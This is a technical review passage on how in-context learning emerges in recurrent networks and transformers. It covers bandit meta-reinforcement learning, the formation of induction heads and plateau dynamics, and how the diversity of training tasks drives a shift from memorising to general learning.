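Their method comes from Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*. Both teams used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to train a recurrent network. The activations of a recurrent network at one step feed into the next, so they can carry information forward. Training works as follows:

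1. The program draws a new task and resets the network's activations.
2. At each step, the network receives its previous action and the resulting reward, and produces its next action.
3. After a set of such episodes, gradient descent adjusts the weights to increase the total reward per episode.

As with the shuffled picture labels, the weights can't store the answer, so the network can do well only if its activations record what has happened so far and influence its later actions.

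Both teams tested the method on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 two-armed bandits with 100 pulls each, then froze the weights. On new bandits, the best networks lost less reward than two standard algorithms, though more than the optimal one, the Gittins index. When the team removed the reward from the input, performance fell to chance.

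The networks of Duan and colleagues earned 83.5 on average with 10 arms and 100 pulls, about the same as the Gittins index (82.8). With 50 arms and 500 pulls, they earned less than the index (438.9 compared with 463.7). The same kind of network closed this gap when Duan and colleagues trained it to imitate the Gittins choices, so it could carry out the better procedure even though reinforcement learning had not produced it.

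### A safe arm and a risky arm

Lange and Sprekeler designed a bandit simple enough to analyse mathematically. The safe arm always pays 0. The risky arm has an average payout $\mu$, drawn at the start of each lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Each pull of the risky arm pays $\mu$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_l$, and a lifetime consists of $T$ pulls. Tasks differ more when $\sigma_p$ is larger, and learning which arm is better takes longer when $\sigma_l$ is larger.

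Suppose an agent explores by pulling the risky arm $n$ times. It then estimates $\mu$ and, for the rest of its life, pulls the risky arm if the estimate $\hat\mu$ is above 0 and the safe arm otherwise. Its expected total reward is

$$R(n) = -n + (T-n)\,E\left[\mu \cdot \mathbf{1}(\hat\mu > 0)\right]$$

The first term is the expected loss from exploring, because the risky arm loses 1 per pull on average. In the second term, $\mathbf{1}(\hat\mu > 0)$ is 1 if the estimate is positive and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is the average reward per pull after exploration. The best number of exploratory pulls, $n^*$, maximises $R(n)$. An agent that never explores always takes the safe arm, so $R(0) = 0$.

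The estimate combines the average observed reward, $\bar r$, with the fact that risky arms average −1:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{-1/\sigma_p^2 + n\bar r/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + n/\sigma_l^2}$$

Noisier rewards change the estimate less. With a spread of 1 and a noise level of 1, a single reward must exceed 1 to make the estimate positive. If the noise level rises to 3, the reward must exceed 9.

In a lifetime of 100 pulls with a spread of 1, two exploratory pulls lose 2 on average. At a noise level of 1, the estimate then comes out positive in 11 percent of lifetimes, and the risky arm's true average in those lifetimes is about 0.39. Averaged over all lifetimes, exploiting the arm for the remaining 98 pulls brings in 4.27, for a net gain of 2.27. At a noise level of 3, the estimate is positive in fewer than 1 percent of lifetimes, and exploitation brings in only 0.13 on average, for a net loss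 of 1.87.

| Noise | No exploration | 1 pull | 2 pulls | 3 pulls | 4 pulls | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.49 | 2.27 | 2.17 | 1.68 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.99 | −1.87 | −2.59 | −3.25 | 0 |

The formula fixes the number of exploratory pulls in advance. An agent that could stop exploring after a few bad rewards would do somewhat better, so learning should be worthwhile in slightly more cases than the formula indicates.

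### Two reasons not to learn

One reason not to learn is that the tasks hardly differ. With a spread of 0.5, the risky arm is better in only 2.3 percent of lifetimes. Even an agent that knew the arm's average payout from the start would gain only 0.42 on average over 100 pulls, less than the average loss from one exploratory pull. Exploring therefore loses more than it gains on average, however low the noise.

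The other reason is that learning takes too long. With a spread of 1 and a noise level of 3, the risky arm is better in 16 percent of lifetimes, and knowing its average from the start would add 8.3 to the expected reward over 100 pulls. An agent that has to explore to find this out would lose more reward than it gained in that time. Over 1,000 pulls, about 20 exploratory pulls would bring an expected net gain of about 25.

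The first reason matches Maynard Smith's expectation about fixed environments. Lange and Sprekeler add that a fixed response can be best even when the right behaviour varies between lifetimes, if an individual can't learn it in time to benefit.

### A threshold in the trained networks

Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks for 30,000 episodes each across a grid of spreads and noise levels, and averaged the results over five training runs. They tested the networks on bandits whose risky arm always had a mean reward of −1, and counted each pull of that arm as exploration.

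The networks' behavior closely matched the theory. In one region of the grid they tried the risky arm before settling on a choice, and in the other they took the safe arm every time, even in separate tests where the risky arm was better. The boundary between the regions was sharp, and longer lifetimes expanded the region where networks learned. The activations of a network that learned settled into one of two patterns, depending on which arm was better, while those of a network that did not learn settled into a single pattern.

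This is a threshold in task settings, and the formula shows why it is sharp. With a spread of 1 and 100 pulls, the best number of exploratory pulls is three at a noise level of 1.5 and zero at 1.6. A single exploratory pull is never best at any level in between, because it gives up as much reward as any other exploratory pull but its one noisy result rarely changes the decision. But expected reward barely changes across the threshold. At a noise level of 1.5, the best strategy earns only 0.18 more than never exploring.

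Transformers can show a similar threshold. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, a 2025 paper on transformers trained on three-armed bandits, exploration did not emerge when the context window was below a critical size. Reward also dropped sharply when each bandit lasted for fewer episodes. An agent gains less from exploring when its memory or lifetime is short.

### Longer lifetimes

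Lange and Sprekeler also tested the effect of lifetime in a grid world, a maze of squares with three rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of 11, but neither moved during an agent's lifetime. Each time the agent reached a reward, it returned to its starting corner, so it could collect a reward it had found again and again.

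Agents trained with lifetimes of 10, 20 and 50 steps developed three different strategies, which became more adaptive as lifetimes got longer. Once an adaptive agent had found the largest reward, it took a shorter route back to it. Near the end of its life, when it could no longer reach that reward in time, it headed for the small one. Agents did worse the more their lifetime in a test differed from the one used in training.

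*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) extends the lifetime of language-model agents to several attempts at a task. Its method, LaMer, trains an agent to maximise reward across those attempts, and the agent adapts between them by reflecting on the feedback in its context. LaMer outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percent on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 percent on Minesweeper and 19 percent on a shopping task. The agents' weights did not change between attempts, so an early mistake could help later only through information about it in the context.

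### Why identical settings can give different results

At a noise level of 1.5, the table has two peaks, at zero and three exploratory pulls, with a loss at one pull. Lange and Sprekeler suspected that networks trained near the boundary might get stuck at either peak. They trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random seeds, using settings close to the boundary, on the side where learning is the better strategy.

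With task settings near the boundary, the networks split into two groups. One group never pulled the risky arm, and the other explored and learned, with widely varying amounts of exploration. Further from the boundary, on either side, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies. Chance therefore affects which strategy a network adopts when the two earn almost the same, but not when one is clearly better.

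Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe how training can become trapped in the strategy of never exploring. A randomly initialised network that happens to pull the best arm doesn't reliably return to it, so exploration reduces total reward and training suppresses it. Once the network stops exploring, it no longer gets the experience it needs to learn to exploit.

Lange and Sprekeler's bandit task shows why this trap should be strongest near the boundary. At a noise level of 1, two exploratory pulls lose 2 units of reward and can gain 4.27, so exploring is worthwhile once the network captures 47 percent of the available gain. At a noise level of 1.5, three pulls lose 3 units and can gain 3.18, so the network has to capture 94 percent. Near the boundary, a partly developed learner therefore earns less than a fixed response, as in the T-mazes that trapped evolutionary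 searches.

Norman and Clune tested their explanation on a bandit with one arm whose reward was the same in every lifetime. When that arm always gave 0.5 and the other arms averaged 0, four of five recurrent networks learned to pull only that arm. They earned 50 in 100 pulls, whereas Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, averaged 123. Longer training did not help. Lowering the fixed reward to 0 removed the immediate loss from exploring, which was enough to make the networks explore and earn high rewards, even though the task now offered less.

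Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in transformers that they trained to add numbers and then tested on longer sums than those in training. At many model sizes, some seeds led to high scores and others to low ones.

### What happens during training

These experiments provide weaker evidence about jumps during training. Lange and Sprekeler report two phases of training. At first, the networks behaved randomly under all conditions, and later the learning and non-learning strategies emerged. They caution that their training procedure may have partly caused this pattern. It included an entropy bonus, an extra reward for unpredictable actions, which they reduced steadily over the 30,000 episodes.

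The bonus was large enough to affect behaviour. Its coefficient started at 1. At that value, if only the next pull counted, a network would maximise its reward plus bonus by pulling the risky arm 27 percent of the time, even though that arm loses 1 per pull on average. By about three-quarters of the way through training, the coefficient had fallen to 0.25, and such a network would pull the risky arm only 2 percent of the time. Random behaviour should therefore decline even in a network that learns nothing about individual bandits.

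Lange and Sprekeler also changed how much later rewards counted. Early in training, each further step into the future reduced a reward's weight to 40 percent of its previous value, so a reward five steps away counted for only 1 percent. By the end, a reward kept 99.9 percent of its weight with each step. Exploration brings rewards later in a lifetime, so training could hardly favour it at first. The timing of the second phase may reflect these two schedules as much as the network's own progress. Removing the schedules would be difficult, because Lange and Sprekeler found that reducing the bonus was crucial for training, and the networks often failed to learn when later rewards counted almost fully from the start.

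Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, tracked how inner loops form in three kinds of task, two of which involved no rewards and therefore no entropy bonus. In one of these, recurrent networks had to learn a new curve in each episode from a series of points. Early in training they could learn only a curve's slow waves, and they needed much more training to learn the fast ones too. In the other, the networks had to learn linear relationships, and they became able to learn the weaker components before the stronger ones. An ordinary network trained on a single linear task learns the stronger components first.

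The third task was a bandit in which the best arm depended on a visible context. At first, learning about one context interfered with learning about the others, but this interference faded over training. In all three tasks, the inner loop developed in stages, but the order of the stages varied. Lange and Sprekeler suggest that the range of tasks and the time available to learn them may explain the differences.

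## Sudden and gradual onset of in-context learning in transformers

Lange and Sprekeler could not separate the timing of their networks' learning from the training schedules they imposed. Transformers provide clearer evidence about timing, because researchers have identified some of the parts required for in-context learning and can record when each forms.

### Two steps that are useless apart

An attention head moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. It computes a query for the current position and a key for each earlier position, and it copies the most from positions whose keys best match the query. Suppose a text mentions an unfamiliar person called Mira Tolvane, and "Mira" appears again later. To predict "Tolvane", the model has to attend to the token that followed "Mira" the first time. In the first layer, however, the key for "Tolvane" depends only on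 that token and its position, not on the word before it, so a single head can't find the right position.

An induction head solves this problem together with a second head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Tolvane" now also holds a record of "Mira".
2. The induction head matches the current "Mira" with that record, attends to "Tolvane" and makes it more likely as the next token.

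Neither step helps to complete the name on its own, and the second needs the first to give it something to match. Together they work for any two tokens, including combinations that never occurred in training.

### A jump early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning as the model's prediction error at the 50th token of a text minus its error at the 500th, which shows how much the text in between helps. The difference started below 0.15 nats, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

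In the large models, the jump in in-context learning came one or two percent of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change caused a visible bump in the overall training loss. The final difference in loss between early and late tokens was about the same across many model sizes. One-layer models never formed induction heads or learned much in context.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, and most of these models had trained on the same text in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore ran two kinds of intervention. In the first, they changed the architecture so that a head could mix the preceding token's key into each key, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then learned in context, and deeper models did so earlier. In the second, they removed individual heads from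 trained models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

They did not remove heads from their full-scale models, so the evidence there was mainly correlational. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found heads that copied random sequences and also did more abstract matching, such as attending to the corresponding word in another language. This made it plausible that induction heads explain most in-context learning in large models, but did not establish it.

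### Why two parts produce a plateau

A small mathematical model shows how two dependent steps can produce a long wait and then a rise. Let $a$ be the strength of the first step and $b$ the strength of the second, and suppose that success is their product, $u = ab$. Training reduces the error $(1-u)^2/2$ by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-u), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-u)$$

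Each part improves at a rate proportional to the strength of the other. If both start out tiny, neither gets much of a signal. With $a = b$, success grows as

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1-u)$$

The same calculation works for one part, where $u = a$, and for three equal parts, where $u = abc$.

| Parts needed | Success at the start | Time to reach 10% | Further time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
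| 2 | 0.0001 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.00000001 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.00000001 | 462 | 2.0 |

The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about as long with two or three parts as with one. The rise looks sudden only because of the wait before it. A lower starting point lengthens that wait moderately with two parts and enormously with three.

The standstill in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation has a different cause, because it lasts until a chance mating brings a workable set of genes together. In the product model, the slope is tiny but not zero, so gradient descent leaves the plateau without any lucky combination, and the starting values determine when it does. The length of the plateau also depends on whether training has already built one of the parts for another purpose. If $b$ is fixed at 1, the other part improves without a plateau, as in the first row of the table.

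### One drop or several

Real networks often make some progress before the jump. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a two-layer attention network, followed by a classifier, on sequences of eight labelled items and a target item, where at least one of the eight was in the same class as the target. Some sequences had entirely new classes, so the network had to find the right label in the sequence.

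Accuracy first rose slowly and then jumped to nearly perfect. During the slow phase, the network learned to pick one of the labels in the sequence at random. With 32 possible labels, this raised accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The two attention steps of an induction head appeared together, exactly when accuracy jumped.

Reddy explains this order with a simplified model that has three strengths: $p$ for the first attention layer, $m$ for matching in the second, and $c$ for the classifier. The correct label's lead over the other labels in the sequence is

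$$z = c\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled items. All three strengths start at zero. Changing $p$ has no effect while $m$ is zero, and changing $m$ has no effect on this lead while $c$ is zero. But $c$ has a second use, because it also helps the classifier rule out labels that aren't in the sequence. It therefore grows first, and its growth creates a slope for the other two. Reddy compares what follows to falling off a cliff in the loss.

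If $L$ is the number of possible labels, the initial slope for $c$ is $(L-N)/(L(2N+1))$. The slope is about 0.044 with 32 labels and eight items, and zero if every possible label appears in every sequence. Reddy tested the zero-slope case on a reduced network that kept only the essential parts of an induction head and the classifier. Only two of six runs learned to use the sequence properly, and the other four settled on a worse solution. The full network also failed to learn reliably in this case. Having every label in every sequence removes an inferior strategy that otherwise led the network towards learning from the sequence. In Risi and colleagues' T-mazes, by contrast, following immediate reward led evolution away from learning.

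The way a network stores its weights can also affect whether in-context learning arrives in one jump or several. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified form of attention that omits softmax, the operation that turns match scores into shares adding up to one. Each prompt contained points from a new linear relationship, and the model had to predict the output for another input, so storing any one relationship in the weights would not have helped.

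In one version of the model, a single matrix replaced the query and key weights. The loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped once, following the same S-shaped curve as in the two-part model. As in that model, the length of the plateau grew with the logarithm of one over the initial size of the weights.

The other version had separate query and key weights, as ordinary transformers do. A head's contribution was then a product of three strengths, and the loss dropped several times, or four times when the inputs had four dimensions. At each drop, the model began to use another direction in which the inputs varied, starting with the direction of greatest variation. The time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance. In an experiment with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the last direction should therefore take 16 times as long to learn as the first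 from the same small initial value.

Both versions ended with the same solution to the same task. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the number of long plateaus by giving each head more pairs of query and key weights. With eight-dimensional inputs, heads with one pair produced eight plateaus, and heads with four pairs produced two. Larger initial weights shortened the plateaus, and with the largest, the loss fell smoothly from the start. Zhang and colleagues note that practical networks often start with weights between these extremes. The single and multiple drops in loss also appeared with softmax attention.

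Harder tasks can bring further jumps because they require more than copying. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, used three tasks that gave different labels to the same items. The prompt contained four labelled examples from one of the tasks and then a different item to label, so the network had to infer which task applied. Accuracy rose in three steps:

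- At 30 to 40 percent, the network ignored the examples and relied on what it had stored about the item.
- At about 75 percent, it also used the labels in the examples, but not which item each label belonged to. A label that is already taken by another item can rule out one of the candidate answers.
- At 100 percent, it combined each item with its label and inferred the task.

The abilities behind a single answer can appear at different times in training. In Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, a transformer read several interleaved series of numbers, each marked with its own symbol, and had to continue a series when it resumed. It learned to predict the second value after the resumption long before it could predict the first. To predict the first value, it had to recall which series the symbol stood for. For the second, it could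 also recognise the series from the value just before. Copies of the language model OLMo saved during training showed a similar gap in translation, where prediction of an answer's second token improved before prediction of its first.

### The type of attention and the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed the first of the induction head's two steps using a one-layer network whose only task was to reproduce the previous token at each position. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable after the network has learned from a given number of examples, not how the network changes during training.

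With softmax attention, the best attention pattern changed abruptly at about 300 examples, from spreading evenly over the sequence to concentrating on the preceding token. Near 300, both patterns are locally stable and the better one switches, much as never exploring and exploring three times compete in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit. With linear attention, as the number of examples grew, the network first began to attend evenly to all tokens and then shifted gradually towards the preceding token. Lavie and colleagues confirmed the difference with ordinary training.

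This abrupt change occurs when one task setting, the amount of data, crosses a threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that linear attention can also produce sharp drops, but these occur over time within a single run, so the two findings don't conflict.

### Chance and the length of the wait

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues trained language models to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The amount of training needed before a model learned the task varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned it earlier on average. To find out what changed when a model suddenly improved, they recorded the attention patterns of the first saved copy that could solve the task and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier copy could therefore already do most of the other processing, but did not yet attend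 to the right places.

They also built a task with a known correct attention pattern. The model saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. A model that uses only two of the three bits can do no better than guess. The loss fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus as the model learned one output bit after another, and the order and timing varied between random seeds. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct input bits, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately, which indicates that the plateaus were caused by having to find where to attend.

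Longer inputs made this search harder. In a related task, Baherwani and colleagues found that learning changed from smooth to abrupt as the inputs grew, and that on the longest inputs the model made no progress without help. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives that, in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that time.

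These delays make it harder to tell whether runs really split into different outcomes. Some of the smallest models in the counting experiment had not learned to continue the sequence by the end of training. They may have been stuck, or they may have been on a plateau and needed more time, since a fixed training budget can make a slow run look like a failed one. The four failed runs in Reddy's experiment are stronger evidence of a real split because they converged on another solution.

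### In-context learning without the copying jump

Olsson and colleagues' measure counts any benefit from earlier text. Most people who use language models think of in-context learning more narrowly, as the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads are also responsible for this narrower ability in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

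They compared induction heads with function-vector heads. A function-vector head's output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. To find function-vector heads, they gave a model prompts in which the examples' answers were shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

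Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on new tasks. Removing induction heads reduced it less, and some of those heads also acted partly as function-vector heads. When they left these overlapping heads in place, removing the other induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy little more than removing heads at random. In the smallest model, both kinds of head contributed about equally to accuracy. Induction heads usually mattered more on the older measure, which is the difference in error between two positions. These results help explain the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, whose causal evidence came from small models and the older measure.

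Induction heads may still matter for how in-context learning develops. They formed significantly earlier in training than function-vector heads. Many heads began as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, but none did the reverse. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help a model learn function-vector heads.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested how much the later ability depends on the earlier jump by removing the incentive to copy. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, they trained two language models, each with a billion weights, on the same 42 billion tokens. They trained one normally. For the other, they ignored the prediction error at every position where a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair, so the model gained nothing from predicting "Tolvane" after "Mira" the second time. This excluded 32 percent of positions. They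 named the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

The characteristic jump disappeared in the HAPAX model. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads suddenly became strong at the matching that induction requires. In the HAPAX model, only one head became strong at it, over 1,800 training steps. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. Training on less data did not cause this difference. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.5 percent for a model with the same number of positions excluded at random, 93.7 percent for the ordinary model, and 13.3 percent for HAPAX.

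Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as translating words or naming capitals, with five examples in each prompt.

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Prompts whose examples never contain the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model's small lead on standard prompts came partly from copying answers that happened to appear among the examples. On the second kind of prompt, both models began to improve at about the same point in training. Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model and contributed to its accuracy.

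This is strong evidence that in-context learning in general does not begin with the copying jump. It is weaker evidence against induction heads as a stepping stone, because HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it. A stricter version, which also ignored near-repetitions, excluded more than half of all positions and reduced repetition accuracy by 89 percent. It scored lower than the ordinary model on standard prompts, but when the examples never contained the answer, it did better on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two models clearly differed.

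The main comparison used one random seed. Two more runs with different seeds, numerical precision and hardware showed similar trends, as did a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights. Accuracy was low on many tasks, averaging only 4 to 6 percent on translation, so abilities that need larger models may develop differently. The experiment also does not prove that the abstract abilities emerged gradually, because the published curves average many tasks and could hide separate jumps, as Chalmers's average over runs could.

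Some matching may have survived partly because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the fragments of a word. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with trained previous-token heads and inserted it into an untrained model. The best matching score among the later heads, which were untrained, rose from 0.076 to 0.122. In terms of the product model, training can build one part for other uses, and the other part can work to some degree by chance before it is trained.

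### Jumps in the system and in the measurement

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many sudden gains in language models come from how researchers score them. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 70 to 90 to 99 percent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 3 to 35 to 90 percent. Accuracy on each token improves smoothly, but the score seems to jump. They were mainly discussing models of different sizes, and they found mostly smooth curves when they switched to continuous measures. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they also accepted that some discontinuities could be real.

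*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested whether all-or-nothing scoring explains sudden jumps in performance, using saved copies of models and two large sets of multiple-choice questions. Performance began to improve only after the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer or a score based on squared errors, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create this jump, although it can exaggerate one.

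A discontinuous metric can't explain the jump seen when induction heads form either, since Olsson and colleagues used a continuous measure. They calculated the difference in prediction error between early and late tokens. But text is full of repetition, so an average over all positions mostly reflects copying. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the same difference only at positions that copying could not predict, the ordinary model no longer improved suddenly, so the jump is real but limited to in-context learning by copying.

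A measure of performance can also rise smoothly while parts of the model change abruptly. In the three-task experiment by Minegishi and colleagues, accuracy rose more smoothly when each layer had several attention heads. The attention patterns of individual heads still changed abruptly, but the heads specialised in parallel, and their combined effect on accuracy was more gradual.

Even in the product model, the plateau depends on the scale. Success satisfies

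$$\ln\frac{u(t)}{1-u(t)} = \ln\frac{u(0)}{1-u(0)} + 2t$$

so its log-odds rise at a constant rate from start to finish, with no plateau and no jump. Someone who could measure the log-odds during the wait could predict when the rise would come. In a real network this requires knowing which parts to measure, and detecting them while their combined effect on the output is still tiny.

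## How many training tasks it takes for in-context learning to appear

Whether training produces in-context learning depends partly on how varied the training tasks are. A network that sees only three pictures with fixed labels can memorise three answers. With 10,000 pictures, it has 10,000 answers to memorise and sees each picture less often in a training run of the same length. Variety therefore makes memorising harder, but it doesn't complicate the general method, which is to find the matching picture in the prompt and copy its label. Chalmers's evolved learning rules became general with about ten tasks. Transformers may need thousands, and the change from memorising to in-context learning can be sharp.

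### Data that favour learning from the prompt

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers to label handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each prompt contained eight labelled characters and another one to label. A character's label normally stayed the same throughout training, so the network could either memorise it or copy it from the prompt. In "bursty" prompts, the character to be labelled appeared three times among the examples. A second character also appeared three times, so picking the most common label did not work. The other prompts contained randomly chosen characters.

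To measure in-context learning, Chan and colleagues used characters the network had never seen and assigned their labels afresh in every prompt. To measure in-weights learning, they used familiar characters that did not appear among the examples. Several changes to the training data strengthened in-context learning:

- a larger share of bursty prompts
- more characters, from 100 to 1,600 and then, by rotating and flipping the images, to 12,800
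- several possible labels for each character, with only one of them used within a prompt
- more variation between drawings of the same character

More characters also slowed memorising, even when Chan and colleagues compared networks that had seen each character equally often.

In most of these experiments, a network was good at one kind of learning or the other. Networks were good at both when some characters were much more common than others. If a character's frequency is proportional to one divided by its rank, the ten most common of 12,800 characters make up 29 percent of all appearances, and most of the rest are very rare. Networks trained on this distribution memorised the ten most common characters and also learned new ones from the prompt. Words in natural languages have roughly the same distribution.

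Recurrent networks of the same size never labelled new characters better than chance after such training. The recurrent networks trained by Wang and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues learned through their activity, but their training gave them no fixed answers to memorise. The failure may therefore occur only when the training data allow in-context learning without requiring it.

### Telling a memoriser from a general learner

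In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose tasks for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with a random input $x$ and the output $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise. The transformer had to predict each output from its input and the examples before it.

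Each network was trained on a fixed set of tasks drawn before training, and the largest set had about a million tasks. Inputs and noise were new in every prompt, so a network could memorise the tasks but not the prompts. The standard training run had 128 million prompts regardless of the number of tasks, which works out to two million prompts per task with 64 tasks and about 3,900 with 32,768.

A perfect memoriser knows the training tasks $w_1, \dots, w_M$ and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

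$$\hat w = \sum_i p_i w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The best method for any task from the wider distribution is ridge regression, which doesn't use the list of training tasks:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $X$ contains the example inputs and $y$ their outputs.

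Suppose each task is a single slope, the training set contains only the slopes 0.5 and 2, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. A new task has a slope of 1.2, and the prompt gives 16 examples, each with an input of 1 and an output of 1.2. The memoriser estimates a slope of 0.51, because 0.5 fits each example slightly better than 2 does, and over 16 examples this adds up to strong evidence for 0.5. Ridge regression estimates 1.18. On the training tasks, the memoriser would do better, because it only has to choose between two slopes.

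Unlike a network that has stored a character's label, this memoriser uses the examples in its prompt to recognise a task it has already learned. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) distinguished memorising, identifying a previously learned task and general-purpose learning, and described transitions between them as the number of tasks or the size of the model grew. Under some conditions their networks did not learn to learn. They also found that performance depended more on how much memory a network could use for its next prediction than on how many weights it had.

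Raventós and colleagues' transformers behaved like the memoriser when trained on up to about 64 tasks. With more tasks they moved smoothly towards ridge regression, so there was no sharp threshold in performance after a fixed amount of training. A threshold appeared with longer training or larger batches. Below about 16,000 tasks, the extra training made the network more like the memoriser. Above about 32,000, it made the network more like ridge regression, although memorising would have given a lower training error. Raventós and colleagues inferred that the change would become perfectly sharp with unlimited training.

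The training tasks did not have to cover every possible task. When Raventós and colleagues increased the length of $w$ from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only about doubled each time, although the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with length. *Specialization-Generalization Transition in Exemplar-Based In-Context Learning* used a measure of variety other than the number of distinct tasks for linear functions, and found a similar change from a specialised solution to a general one.

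These experiments established the pattern but not its cause. A network might stop memorising because it runs out of capacity, because memorising takes too long, or because training favours simple solutions.

### A race against memorising

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explained the threshold as a race between memorising labels and learning to copy them from the prompt. They gave a one-layer transformer prompts with 100 labelled items, followed by an unlabelled copy of one of them. Each item was a random list of numbers with one of two fixed labels. When the training set had far fewer than 10,000 items, the network memorised their labels and could not label new ones. When it had far more, the network learned to copy from the prompt instead of memorising.

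Their simplified model has two separate parts whose outputs add up. One memorises labels. The other copies them, and has a matching strength $m$ and a label strength $w$, much like the two-part model of an induction head. The copying part improves according to

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}\,w e^m, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}\left(e^m - c_2 w\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt and $c_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The important quantity is $c$, the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label. It starts at about 1/2 and falls as the network memorises. If it reaches zero before copying works, there is no error left to correct and copying never develops.

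Copying wins if the time it needs, $t_{copy}$, is shorter than the time needed to memorise $K$ items, $t_{mem}$:

$$t_{copy} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-m_0} \;<\; t_{mem} \propto K^{0.7}$$

Here $m_0$ is the initial matching strength. Nguyen and Reddy derived the left side and measured the exponent on the right in separate experiments on memorising alone. With $N = 100$, $m_0 = 0$ and a threshold of exactly 10,000 items, the times are as follows, in arbitrary units:

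| Items in the training set | Time to memorise | Time to learn copying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 251 | Memorising |
| 10,000 | 251 | 251 | Either |
| 100,000 | 1,256 | 251 | Copying |

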